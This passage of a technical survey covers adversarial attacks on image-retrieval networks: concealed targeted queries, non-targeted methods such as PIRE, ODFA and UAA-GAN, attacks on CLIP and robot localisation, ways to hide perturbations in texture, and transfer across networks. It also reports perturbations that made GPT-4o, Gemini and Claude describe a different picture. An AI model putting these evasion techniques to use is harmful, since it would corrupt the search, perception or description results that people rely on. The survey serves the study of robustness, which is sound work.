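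Most of these experiments used no distortion penalty, yet the search ended much closer to the flower than to the target image, which would have been a perfect solution. In the matched test, the resulting pictures had almost exactly the target's vector. The equations therefore have at least two approximate solutions that are far apart, and a search that starts from the flower finds the nearer one, which is direct evidence that the inversion is local.

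However, two unrelated photographs differ so much that a picture can be closer to the flower than to the tower and still have obvious noise.

### Whether the query gives the target away

With the tensor loss, the target showed through on the carrier, which defeats the purpose of a concealed query. The tensor records where each response occurs, so copying it requires edges and textures that produce the right responses in the right places. As a result, the target's outlines start to appear on the carrier, and Tolias and colleagues had to add a distortion penalty to suppress them.

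They then tested whether a search engine could recover the target from the network's responses to the altered picture, even if the target was not visible in the pixels. They reconstructed an image from the grid that the network computed for the altered picture, using the method of Mahendran and Vedaldi at several image sizes. The reconstruction revealed the target only when they had made the query with the tensor loss, and it resembled the target less when the image sizes differed from those used in the attack.

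The result favours the histogram loss, which is robust to several kinds of pooling and does not copy the layout. The loss best suited to systems with local re-ranking is therefore the one that risks revealing what the attack is meant to hide.

Whichever loss is used, the attack hides the user's photograph but not its subject. A successful attack gives the altered picture the same pooled vector as the user's photograph, and the search engine computes that vector to run the search. Anything that someone could reconstruct from the photograph's vector, they could also reconstruct from the altered picture's. The engine also produces the list of results, so a company that stores a picture of a flower along with twenty photographs of a tower can guess what the user was looking for.

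### Attacks that only push the vector away

Four other methods aim to make a query useless for search. All are non-targeted, and their perturbations were made with access to the extractor.

Liu and colleagues call theirs Perturbations for Image Retrieval Error (PIRE). For each query, it solves

$$\max_r\ \|f(x_c+r)-f(x_c)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The search must start from a random perturbation, because with no perturbation the distance is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is also zero. Adam then increases the distance for 200 or 500 steps. The resulting changes are so small that saving the image would round many of them away. In the first version, Liu and colleagues multiplied every change by ten. The refined version enlarges the changes only enough to survive rounding.

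PIRE was tested on Oxford5k and Paris6k, the original versions of the two landmark collections, with a ResNet101 trained for landmark search. On Oxford5k, mAP fell from 78.4 to 23.0 after 200 steps and to 3.9 after 500. Random noise that degraded the picture about as much had a much smaller effect. For queries that used the whole photograph, the noise lowered mAP only from 74.4 to 71.5, while PIRE lowered it to 2.3, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

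Liu and colleagues also altered the stored pictures that show the same building as the query. For one Oxford query, attacking the query alone cut average precision from 93.9 to 2.8, and altering the relevant stored pictures in the same way raised it to 34.5. For a Paris query, the corresponding figures were 89.5, 7.4 and 48.9. Pictures of one building seem to move partly in the same direction, even though each perturbation starts from random noise. Two queries are too few to establish this, but it would make sense if similar pictures share their most sensitive directions.

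*Open Set Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail the negated-vector attack, known as the opposite-direction feature attack (ODFA). For each query, the attack minimises $\|f(x)+f(x_c)\|^2$ with vectors of length 1. When each colour value can change by at most 8 levels out of 255, the attack takes only ten steps of one level each.

The experiments compared ODFA with attacks that change a classifier's output. In the pedestrian search test, the network was trained on photographs of 751 people and tested on 750 others. A classifier attack lowers the score of whichever training person the query most resembles. This moves the query's vector away from that training person, but not necessarily away from other photographs of the person in the query. ODFA avoids this problem by using the query's own vector. It had no clear advantage on the small photographs of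 CIFAR-10, where the training and test classes are the same, which supports this explanation. The journal version, *U-Turn* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), reports tests on five retrieval collections. ODFA removed the true matches from the top ranks and succeeded consistently more often than classifier attacks.

PIRE and ODFA both optimise each picture separately. Li and colleagues instead compute one universal perturbation and add it to every query. They trained it on 1,691 landmark photographs, using three different losses:

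- The label-based loss divides the pictures into clusters and makes a classifier assign each picture to the wrong one.
- The pair-based loss makes a picture from the farthest cluster score as more similar than one from the query's own.
- The list-based loss tries to reverse the order of the whole ranking, with most weight on the top places.

The list-based loss worked best, lowering the score of ResNet101 with generalised-mean pooling by an average of 68% across several benchmarks and measures. The label-based loss lowered it by only 24%, which agrees with Zheng and colleagues' findings on attacking classes. After the pair-based and list-based attacks, searches for buildings mostly returned sculptures and oil paintings. These losses don't target particular results, but they push queries towards distant clusters, so one pattern can send many pictures to the same part of the feature space.

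The fourth method trains a network to make the perturbations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN*, call it UAA-GAN. A generator receives a picture and outputs a perturbation for it. Its loss has three terms:

- The metric term requires the altered picture's vector to be farther from the original than a real neighbour's vector is, by a fixed margin.
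- The reconstruction term penalises changes to the pixels.
- The last term rewards the generator when a second network, the discriminator, mistakes the altered picture for an ordinary one.

After training, the generator needs only one pass and no gradients for each new query. Zhao and colleagues write that the extractor's architecture could remain a black box. But the metric term can train the generator only if gradients pass back through the extractor, so training still requires the kind of access Tolias and colleagues had.

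With VGG16 and generalised-mean pooling, UAA-GAN lowered mAP on Oxford5k from 84.9 to 9.3, while random noise of the same strength lowered it only to 84.7. Training the generator on 2,000 general ImageNet photographs, without a landmark collection, worked nearly as well, lowering mAP to 11.2. The attack was less effective in a face search, where the right person still came first for 21.5% of queries, compared with 71.3% before the queries were altered.

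Three of the groups tested ResNet101 with generalised-mean pooling on Oxford5k.

| Attack | Source of the perturbation | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIRE | 500 steps for each query | 78.4 | 3.9 |
| UAA-GAN | One pass through a trained generator | 86.2 | 13.7 |
| Universal, list-based | The same pattern for every query | 86.2 | 31.7 |

The scores suggest that attacks do more damage when they are tailored more closely to the individual image. The comparison is rough because each group set its own limits on the perturbation and the systems' scores without an attack differ by almost eight points.

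### Why leaving is easier than arriving

An attacker who only wants to move an image's feature vector away from its original position can choose any direction, and the best is the one in which the features respond most strongly to changes in the pixels. To reach a target vector, the attacker has to close the gap in every direction, including those in which the features hardly respond.

In the three-pixel example, an attacker who uses only the strong feature can move the vector by 0.28 with a pixel change of length 0.14. Reaching the target, which is also 0.28 away, takes a pixel change of length 2.00.

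The ranking has a similar asymmetry. A small turn of the flower query removes the correct result from first place, but the tower comes first only after a much larger turn. To get the tower's scores as well, an attacker has to turn the query all the way.

ODFA can separate a query from its neighbours without getting close to its target, the negated feature vector. The ResNet50 features that Zheng and colleagues attack are averages of responses that the network has already cut off at zero, so none of the 2,048 numbers can be negative. No picture can therefore produce the negated vector, and the lowest possible similarity between two pictures is 0, not the −1 that Zheng and colleagues describe it as approaching. Even a perfect attack would leave the query at 71% of its starting distance from the negated vector. A remainder that large would have been a failure in the experiments of Sabour and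 colleagues, but it is enough for ODFA because a query whose features are at right angles to the original ones has lost its neighbours.

For image search, it remains unclear how much harder a targeted attack is in practice than a non-targeted one, because the published tests also differ in how much they let pixels change. Tolias and colleagues ran targeted attacks and mostly let the pixels change freely, whereas PIRE, ODFA and the other non-targeted attacks limit the change to every pixel. In classifier tests by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, targeting a particular label took up to about four times the mean squared error of a non-targeted attack. The ratio may well be higher for search, because a feature vector is a more demanding target than a label.

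### Image-text search and robot localisation in 2025 and 2026

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) extends the non-targeted attacks to CLIP, a newer system that places pictures and captions in one vector space, so a user can search for pictures by typing a description. The paper attacks a version of CLIP built on a vision transformer, a network that computes attention weights to determine how much each patch of the picture contributes to the representation of every other patch. The loss is designed both to move the picture's vector away from its original position and to shift attention away from the patches that originally received the most.

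They altered every picture in the collection but none of the captions, optimising each picture separately for 250 steps and changing no colour value by more than 2 levels out of 255. On COCO, a collection of photographs with captions, 99.4% of searches with a caption then failed to return its own picture first, and 98.1% failed to return it in the first ten. Of the searches with an altered picture, 99.8% failed to return a correct caption first.

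Silva and colleagues' definition of success includes captions that CLIP would have missed anyway, so these percentages overstate the damage somewhat. However, altering the whole collection may have made the attack harder than altering a single picture, because each picture competed with others that had also moved away from their captions rather than with intact ones.

The attention term contributed almost nothing to these results. Moving the vector alone gave 99.42% for first place, and the combined loss gave 99.43%. The 2019 approach therefore still works for search on a transformer with a very small pixel limit. The attacker doesn't need to know the captions, because CLIP places a picture near its caption, and moving the picture away from its old position usually moves it away from the caption too.

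Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, studied robots that find their position by matching the camera's view to a collection of known places. To save memory, these robots compress each feature vector by product quantisation, which cuts the vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest entry in a small codebook. With eight pieces and 256 entries per codebook, the compressed vector fits into 64 bits.

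Choosing the nearest entry gives no useful gradient, because the choice stays the same until the piece crosses a boundary and then changes at once. Li and Shang replace this choice with a probability for each entry that varies smoothly with the features. The attack lowers the probability of the correct entry and changes the distribution as a whole, while altering pixel values by at most 8 levels out of 255.

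The table gives the share of queries for which a ResNet18 system ranked a correct place first on Pittsburgh250k, a collection of 250,000 street pictures.

| Code length | No attack | Ordinary gradient attack | Attack on the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 81.7% | 51.2% | 36.9% |
| 32 bits | 85.2% | 59.6% | 47.1% |
| 64 bits | 87.5% | 65.4% | 54.8% |

The paper's text gives a fall from 85.2% to 36.9% for 32-bit codes, but 36.9% is the result for 16-bit codes. The correct fall for 32-bit codes is from 85.2% to 47.1%.

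These figures are weaker evidence about altered pictures than they appear, because the attack network also adds offsets directly to the pieces of the feature vector. Someone who controls only the picture cannot do this, and Li and Shang do not report how much of the damage comes from the pixels. In further tests on eleven place-recognition methods, they inserted the perturbation between two stages of the software. They also report larger position errors for a wheeled robot and a drone on six outdoor routes, but they injected those perturbations into the localisation software instead of changing the scene in front of the camera.

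The signs of the losses are worth checking before reproducing either attack. Minimising the embedding term printed by Silva and colleagues would keep the vector where it is, and minimising the two code terms printed by Li and Shang would preserve the code. The reported damage suggests that the programs did the opposite.

Both attacks are non-targeted, as is Kira and colleagues' attack on transformer-based place recognition. The targeted evidence for current networks comes from vector matching rather than search results. Salman and colleagues matched the vectors of arbitrary pairs of pictures in CLIP and ImageBind, a step that a concealed query depends on. Tolias and colleagues compared search scores, but they used networks that were already several years old in 2019.

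## How visible the changes are

When Tolias and colleagues did not penalise distortion, their altered flower images matched the hidden photographs closely, but a typical colour value changed by about 34 levels out of 255, which is easy to see. Whether this matters depends on what the attacker needs the image to look like.

### Looking like the carrier, or only unlike the target

A pirated photograph has to look like the carrier, whereas a concealed query only has to hide the target. Tolias and colleagues therefore accept visible noise, but they still report distortion as the distance from the carrier.

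An image can be close to the carrier and still visibly contain the target. Suppose a flower photograph, the carrier, and a tower photograph, the target, typically differ by 80 levels per colour value. A blend of 90% flower and 10% tower changes the flower by only 8 levels, yet the tower shows through like a faint double exposure. Random noise of 34 levels damages the flower far more but shows nothing of the tower. The blend is also still 72 levels away from the tower photograph, so measuring the distance to the target would not reveal the problem either.

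Tolias and colleagues saw this fault with their tensor loss, which made the target's outlines visible, but it also occurs without that loss. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that commercial image-description models would describe a different target picture. They noticed that successful perturbations contained clearer shapes from the target than failed ones.

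### Five measures of distortion

The largest pixel change is the biggest difference in any one colour value. The mean squared error (MSE) squares all the differences and averages them, and its square root is the typical change. With values from 0 to 1, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}} .$$

A higher PSNR means less distortion, and halving the typical change adds 6 dB. If every value changes by 8 levels out of 255, the PSNR is 30.1 dB.

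The size of the largest change does not depend on how many values change, and MSE and PSNR do not depend on where the changes are. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that erasing a few important edges can alter what people see while barely affecting such measures.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) splits it into three factors, for brightness, contrast and structure. The usual form combines the last two. For windows $a$ and $b$ it is

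$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ab}+c_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2} ,$$

where $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are near zero. Identical windows score 1.

A patch of sky might vary in brightness by 1 level and a patch of leaves by 40. Adding the same random noise of 5 levels to both gives each a PSNR of 34.2 dB. With the usual constants, SSIM is 0.71 for the sky and 0.99 for the leaves, which is much closer to how people would see them.

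SSIM handles colour less well. *Anti-I2V* (2026), a method that protects photographs from being turned into fake videos, makes its changes in a colour space designed around human vision. Its SSIM of 0.80 is the lowest of the six methods compared, but the paper argues that SSIM and PSNR penalise colour shifts that people hardly notice.

The same method comes third on the fifth measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). LPIPS passes both pictures through a trained network and adds up weighted differences between the network's responses at several layers, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A lower score means more similar pictures. Because LPIPS is a neural network, *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines whether changes too small to see can reverse its results. The common version of LPIPS also uses AlexNet, the network that Tolias and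 colleagues attacked in most of their tests, so a local inversion attack designed to change AlexNet's responses would probably raise the score more than the visible change warrants.

*RAID* (2025), a collection of altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, shows how these scores vary with the largest permitted change. The average SSIM fell from 0.85 at 8 levels to 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32, while the average LPIPS rose from 0.09 to 0.24 and then 0.40. The paper warns that people may still see the change when LPIPS is low, because the score only measures distortion.

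### No single threshold fits human sight

If one of these measures matched human sight, changes would become visible at the same score whatever their pattern. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this with photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Viewers increased a change step by step until they could just notice a difference from the original. The analysis used the 42 of 68 viewers who passed all the attention checks.

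In the macaw image, the median viewer noticed an adversarial perturbation once its typical size reached about 2 levels. When every colour value instead moved towards mid-grey by the same amount, the median threshold was about 8.5 levels. These thresholds correspond to PSNRs of roughly 42 dB and 29.5 dB.

The size of the largest change didn't predict visibility any better. On the cat, viewers noticed a change to a patch of 8 by 12 pixels when it reached 35 levels, but they noticed a change to a patch of 101 by 101 pixels at only 12 levels. Visibility also depended on position. When 288 red values changed by the same amount, viewers noticed at 37 levels if the values were around the cat's eyes and at 62 levels if they were scattered over the picture. A formula that uses only the sizes of the changes gives the same result for both arrangements.

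Sen and colleagues found that SSIM and distances between deep features did not fit the viewers' judgements either. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) is more favourable to deep features, reporting a correlation of 0.94 between AlexNet-based LPIPS and how visible people found adversarial changes. It also reports that even an untrained network did better than Euclidean distance. The two results are compatible because a measure can rank attacks roughly by visibility even if no single threshold works for every pattern. Sen and colleagues also included artificial patches and dots, which are harder to cover with one rule than typical attacks.

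### How much similarity a cleaner flower costs

Tolias and colleagues measured the trade-off between distortion and similarity on AlexNet, using four weights for the distortion penalty. The targets were the 70 landmark queries of RParis, and the carrier was the flower. They used the histogram loss at several image sizes and blurred the picture before resizing, which makes the result less sensitive to the search engine's own resizing. They divide the distortion by the number of pixel values, so it is the mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance, typical change and PSNR below are calculated from their two averages.

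| Penalty weight | Similarity to the target | Remaining distance | Mean squared error | Typical change, in levels out of 255 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.14 | 0.0177 | 34 | 17.5 dB |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.16 | 0.0083 | 23 | 20.8 dB |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.30 | 0.0026 | 13 | 25.9 dB |
| 10 | 0.767 | 0.68 | 0.0008 | 7 | 31.0 dB |

Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 0.1 cuts the typical change by about a third and increases the distance to the target by only 0.02. Raising it from 1 to 10 cuts the typical change by a little under half but more than doubles the distance. The linear analysis predicts this pattern because a penalty first makes the attacker give up the parts of the target that need the most pixel change.

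The table also shows that a close match did not require the 34 levels. Because the weight was zero, the search did not penalize changes, even those that contributed almost nothing to the match.

How much of the search result survives at each weight is harder to judge. Without a penalty, these queries scored 1.2 points of mAP below the real ones. Tolias and colleagues give similarities for the other weights, but no search scores. At a weight of 10, the remaining distance guarantees the order of two stored pictures only if their scores under the target differ by more than about 1.4, which would hardly ever happen. The results could still be useful, but the similarity alone does not show whether they are.

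The curve comes from a single carrier, so it may reflect this flower photograph as much as the method. Another photograph might respond more strongly to small changes, or have larger plain areas where the same noise would be more obvious. The amount of noise needed to reach a given similarity could also be quite different for a current extractor, since AlexNet dates from 2012 and was trained to classify photographs, not to search for them.

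The curve is probably not the best possible for AlexNet either. Sabour and colleagues capped every change at 10 levels on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and on average only 12% of the starting distance remained. If the flower's vector started at right angles to the targets, a weight of 10 left 48% of the distance. But Sabour and colleagues had an easier task, because they matched one layer's vector at one image size, and they also allowed more optimisation steps.

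### Hiding noise in texture

Noise is harder to see among leaves or gravel than in a clear sky. Neighbouring pixels in the sky are almost equal, so noise supplies nearly all of the local contrast, while those in leaves or gravel already differ by much more than the noise adds. Vision researchers call this effect contrast masking. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) includes a distortion measure based on it, and an attacker can use it to decide where to put the changes.

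A perceptual mask estimates, for each pixel, the largest change that a viewer would not notice. The mask that Fernandez and colleagues use combines two effects. The texture term depends on the brightness gradient $G$, which measures how sharply brightness changes around the pixel:

$$M = 1.84\,\frac{G^{2.4}}{G^2+26^2} .$$

The brightness term $L$ depends on the average brightness $B$ of the surroundings. When they are brighter than mid-grey, $L$ is $3 + 3(B-127)/128$. When they are darker, $L$ rises as they get darker, because people notice changes less there. The printed formula for dark surroundings falls to 0 just below mid-grey and then jumps to 3, so it probably lacks a constant of 3. The mask adds the two terms and subtracts 30% of the smaller one, since the effects overlap. It then scales the result for each colour and allows blue to change about five times as much as green, because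 the eye is less sensitive to shifts in blue.

The next table shows the results of these formulas for two invented patches with a brightness of 190, at the overall strength of 3 that Fernandez and colleagues chose.

| Patch | Gradient | Mask value | Largest change to green | Largest change to blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 2 | 4.5 | 1.7 levels | 8.5 levels |
| Leaves | 60 | 11.1 | 4.1 levels | 21 levels |

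Fernandez and colleagues compared the mask with an ordinary cap on one photograph of the sea. They could see the perturbation in the water and the sky with a cap of 4 levels, but found it much harder to see with the mask, although the largest change was 23 levels. SSIM matched what they saw, scoring 0.94 for the mask and 0.91 for the cap, but PSNR was higher for the cap, at 36.4 dB against 34.4 dB. This is only one picture, judged by the people who made it, but the result agrees with the sky and leaves example. They also found that LPIPS captured masking less well than the hand-written formulas when the changes were this small.

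A smoothness penalty adds the squared difference between neighbouring values of the perturbation to the loss. A pattern that alternates between +5 and −5 levels differs by 10 from one pixel to the next, so it adds 100 per pair of neighbours. A gradual rise of 5 levels over ten pixels adds only 0.25 per pair. The optimiser therefore replaces grain with gradual changes of shade, which are less noticeable in a sky. An attacker can also apply the penalty only where the carrier is smooth.

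Both techniques rule out pixel changes that the attacker might need to reach the target. An image of a flower against a plain wall leaves less room to hide changes than one of a flower in a meadow, so a textured carrier image should allow a closer match to the target for the same visible change.

### Active Image Indexing

*Active Image Indexing* uses these gradients to improve retrieval under a strict limit on visible change. It alters a picture so that its vector moves towards the rounded version of that vector. The stored code remains the same, so altered and unaltered pictures can share an index.

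Fernandez and colleagues altered 10,000 pictures in a collection of a million, then searched with edited copies of the altered pictures, such as cropped or blurred ones. Their extractor was a ResNet50 trained to detect copies. The index stored 8 bytes per picture instead of 2,048, and searching it was about 500 times faster than an exhaustive search.

| Edit before the search | Original ranked first, picture not altered | Original ranked first, picture altered |
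|---|---|---|
| Strong brightening | 28% | 92% |
| Blur | 48% | 96% |
| JPEG compression | 72% | 99% |
| Crop to half the area | 14% | 29% |
| Average over all tests | 45% | 75% |

The average gain is 30 percentage points, but the paper's abstract gives 40%. An exhaustive search without compressed codes ranked the right original first in 99% of cases, so nearly all the failures came from the index. With a more precise index of 32 bytes per picture, the method raised the average only from 92% to 94%.

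The altered pictures had an average PSNR of 43.8 dB and an average SSIM of 0.98. The largest change in each picture averaged 14.5 levels, well above the usual cap of 8, because the mask concentrates the changes where they are hard to see. Fernandez and colleagues describe the perturbation as very hard to notice, if not invisible, but they report no test with viewers. The differences from the originals form a regular pattern, which they attribute to how the system resizes each picture before extracting features.

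The method helped more when the changes were more visible. In a test that also required the system to reject pictures not in the collection, the score doubled at about 43 dB and tripled with the more visible changes at 30 dB. The method raised the average for all five extractors tested, including a vision transformer, whose average rose from 65% to 77%. It also beat two watermarking methods, which hide an identifying number in the picture. They recovered the number in 42% and 48% of cases on average.

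These results don't show that an attacker could turn a flower's vector into a tower's, a much larger change, at a PSNR of 43.8 dB. In the flower experiment, the cleanest pictures had a PSNR of 31.0 dB and were still far from the target.

### Saving the picture

Rounding to 8 bits adds an error of about 0.3 levels to a typical colour value. This is negligible compared with the changes in the flower experiment, and small compared with those in *Active Image Indexing*. But if an optimiser's perturbation consists of many changes smaller than half a level, rounding erases them.

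Liu and colleagues measured how much visible quality images lost when PIRE's changes were enlarged to survive rounding. On the Oxford queries after 200 steps, the average SSIM was 0.757 with the tenfold enlargement and 0.801 with the refined version. Longer optimisation made the attack stronger but lowered SSIM to 0.738. Figures calculated before an image is saved can therefore understate how visible the changes are in the uploaded file.

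JPEG compression removes more. It cuts the picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds fine patterns more coarsely than broad ones because people notice fine detail less. With the usual rounding table for brightness at quality 75, the finest pattern disappears from a flat area if its typical size is below about 3 levels, while a change in the brightness of the whole block can survive at about half a level. Many JPEG files also store colour at half the resolution of brightness, which removes fine changes in blue, the colour that the perceptual mask allows to vary most.

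Compression thus tends to delete the changes that an attacker hides from human viewers. Some hidden changes can survive, as the JPEG result for *Active Image Indexing* shows. Fernandez and colleagues also optimised over random edits that included an approximation of JPEG, but this took over 20 times as long and raised the overall average only from 75% to 76%.

Larger perturbations can survive compression even when the target is another picture. Zhao, Li and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 levels and saved the results at quality 75. Their attack still succeeded in 97% of attempts on GPT-4o, 82% on Gemini 2.5 and 68% on Claude 3.7, while three older methods succeeded in at most 10%.

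### What viewers notice

No viewer study found so far tests targeted image retrieval. The closest is by Zhao, Li and colleagues, whose perturbations also copy a target picture's features. They showed people 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures in random order and asked which were which. When changes could reach 16 levels, viewers identified 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the unaltered ones. When changes could reach 8 levels, the figures were 27.4% and 7%.

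The less visible setting was also less effective on some models. Lowering the limit from 16 to 8 levels reduced the success rate from 94% to 69% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only from 100% to 98% on Grok 4.7.

In a second test, ten people saw 40 pictures, each altered by one of four methods. They were told, falsely, that half were unaltered, and asked to pick the 20 most altered. They picked 32% of the pictures altered by the new method and 84% of those altered by AnyAttack. Since everyone had to pick exactly half, these figures rank the methods but don't show how often people would notice each method's changes. The ranking again differs from the one given by the pixel measures. By those measures, a third method, SSA-CWA, made slightly larger changes than AnyAttack, but viewers picked only 54% of its pictures.

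Viewers were much better at spotting changes in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), where 330 participants judged photographs of birds altered to fool a classifier. They noticed over 80% of the changes at a limit of 8 levels and more than half at 4 levels, but few at the lowest limits. By contrast, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that viewers did no better than chance on face photographs at a limit of 4 levels.

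The procedure probably explains part of the disagreement. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants examples of altered pictures, and each participant saw the same bird unaltered and at all four strengths. Most people who come across an altered picture have no such help. The noise patterns also differed, because an attack on a classifier need not produce the same noise as one that copies features.

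Smaller studies also found large differences between methods under similar conditions. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight viewers judged 81% to 89% of the pictures from three attacks to be modified, compared with 43% of those from a fourth, DiffAttack, and 8.5% of the unaltered pictures. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning detected 4.2% of the small altered patches that the method had placed and shaped to be hard to see, compared with 94.5% of those from an ordinary patch attack. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a standard procedure for such tests, in which each participant rates 106 real and altered pictures and must pass attention checks. This may make future results easier to compare.

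The flower pictures made with the heaviest penalty had a typical change of 7 levels, close to the roughly 6 levels in the 8-level test by Zhao, Li and colleagues. If the patterns are equally noticeable, about a quarter of viewers might spot one when told to look, and many more might under the conditions that Redgrave and Czajka used. The pictures that closely matched their targets had changed by 23 to 34 levels, far more than in any of these tests with a stated limit, and most people would probably notice something wrong with them. Visible changes would not matter to a user who only wants to hide the tower, but none of these studies tested whether viewers could recognise a hidden target.

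## What happens when parts of the system are unknown

In the search experiments so far, the attacker ran the same extractor as the search engine, usually with the same settings. An attacker querying a real engine may not know how it pools the network's responses, how much it shrinks the picture or which network it runs. A concealed query still works almost as well if only the pooling is unknown, but it fails almost completely if the network is unknown.

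### Unknown pooling

Tolias and colleagues optimised the flower on AlexNet, searched with AlexNet at the same image size, and changed only the pooling. The table shows the mAP of the real queries on RParis and how much lower the mAP was for the altered flowers with each loss.

| Pooling in the search system | Real queries | Generalised mean only | Average over several pooling methods | Histogram | Tensor |
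|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 37.0 | −0.5 | −0.0 | −0.8 | −0.0 |
| Sum | 32.9 | −4.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Maximum by region | 44.1 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.0 |
| Weighted sum | 38.2 | −1.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.0 |

A flower image optimised only for the generalised mean did worst under sum pooling. The generalised mean with *p* = 3 depends mostly on the strong responses, so the optimiser can match it with the wrong mixture of strong and weak ones. A plain sum weights all responses equally, so the wrong mixture gives a different result.

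Averaging the loss over several pooling methods almost removes the problem, even for regional and weighted pooling, which the average apparently did not include. The histogram loss does about as well and doesn't need a list of candidate pooling methods. On ResNet18 with weighted pooling, it stayed within 1.3 points of the real queries on all four benchmarks.

### Why resizing spoils fine perturbations

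Suppose a perturbation adds 5 levels to one column of pixels, subtracts 5 from the next, and keeps alternating across a picture 1,024 pixels wide. Bilinear interpolation, a common way to shrink pictures for a network, makes each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest old ones. At a width of 768 pixels, the pattern becomes +3.3, 0, −3.3, repeated. At 512 pixels, every new pixel falls midway between a raised column and a lowered one, so the pattern disappears.

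The result also depends on the software. Some implementations of bilinear interpolation line up the corner pixels of the old and new pictures, which at 512 pixels turns the same stripes into a gradual shift from +5 at one edge to −5 at the other. Tolias and colleagues noticed that different implementations produced different feature vectors, and traced this to fine detail in the large picture. Adversarial perturbations consist largely of such detail.

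One remedy is to average the loss over several image sizes, which steers the optimiser towards patterns that work at all of them rather than at just one. Each size adds its own set of equations, but the image still has far more values to adjust than there are equations. ResNet18 outputs 512 numbers after pooling, so ten sizes would make 5,120 equations, while a picture of 1,024 by 768 pixels has more than two million adjustable values.

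The other remedy is to blur the picture slightly before shrinking it when computing the loss. The attacker still submits the unblurred picture. For a reduction to 512 pixels, Tolias and colleagues' formula gives a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.6 pixels. This cuts the alternating stripes to about a third of their strength, but weakens a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels by only 2%. Fine stripes therefore reduce the loss much less than before, and the optimiser relies more on broad patterns, which survive resizing.

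The next table shows how much the histogram attack's mAP dropped on ResNet18 when the search system shrank its images to 512 pixels. Both versions of the attack averaged the loss function over several image sizes.

| Benchmark | Real queries | Loss without blurring | Loss with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROxford | 22.4 | 11.2 | 7.4 |
| RParis | 49.7 | 20.7 | 11.9 |
| Holidays | 82.8 | 17.1 | 4.9 |
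| Copydays | 82.1 | 20.6 | 11.3 |

On RParis, the flower images scored 42% lower than the real queries without blurring and 24% lower with it. Blurring had less effect at 768 pixels, where it narrowed the gap on RParis from 7.2 to 6.0 points but widened it on ROxford from 3.7 to 5.3.

The histogram loss had no advantage here. With blurring, the attack using the simpler global-vector loss lost about as much, 11.1 points on RParis at 512 pixels. On ResNet18, the histogram attack with blurring and several sizes took 40.6 seconds per query, about ten times as long as matching the global vector at one size.

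The choice of sizes also matters. When Tolias and colleagues spaced them logarithmically, with more of them at the small end, the attack worked better for very small search sizes but worse for larger ones. Search networks use different image sizes, so an attacker who doesn't know the network must cover a wide range.

### Unknown whitening

Whitening divides each component by its typical spread, which magnifies errors in the components that normally vary little. If one component typically varies by 0.1 and another by 0.01, an error of 0.005 in each becomes 0.05 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

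Tolias and colleagues optimised the flower images on AlexNet without whitening, then added whitening to the search system. The table gives mAP on RParis for the histogram attack with blurring.

| Search system | Real queries | Altered flowers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size, no whitening | 41.3 | 40.2 | 1.1 |
| Original size, whitening | 47.5 | 47.3 | 0.2 |
| 768 pixels, no whitening | 40.2 | 39.4 | 0.8 |
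| 768 pixels, whitening | 48.0 | 42.9 | 5.1 |

Neither the smaller size nor the whitening did much harm alone, but together they lowered the score by 5.1 points, probably because resizing introduces small errors that whitening then enlarges. Tests that change one setting at a time can therefore underestimate how hard it is to attack a real engine, where several settings are unknown at once.

### An unseen network

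For their hardest test, Tolias and colleagues optimised the flowers on AlexNet and ResNet18 together and searched with VGG16. On RParis, the real queries scored 54.0 and the flowers scored 6.6, a loss of 47.4 points. The losses were 34.9 of 38.1 points on ROxford, 72.6 of 85.7 on Holidays and 72.9 of 80.0 on Copydays. An unrelated query also finds a few relevant pictures by chance, so the attack may not account for any of the remaining points.

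The same flower images still worked on the two networks used to make them. On RParis, they lost 5.5 points on AlexNet and 0.8 on ResNet18 with weighted pooling. Images made to match AlexNet alone had lost only 1.2 points on it, so matching both networks at once made the match on AlexNet worse and still didn't transfer to a third network.

The linear approximation helps explain this failure. Let $J_A$ be the Jacobian of the attacker's network and $J_B$ that of the search engine's. The attacker's perturbation has the form $r = J_A^\top a$, so it changes the engine's features by about

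$$J_B\, J_A^\top a .$$

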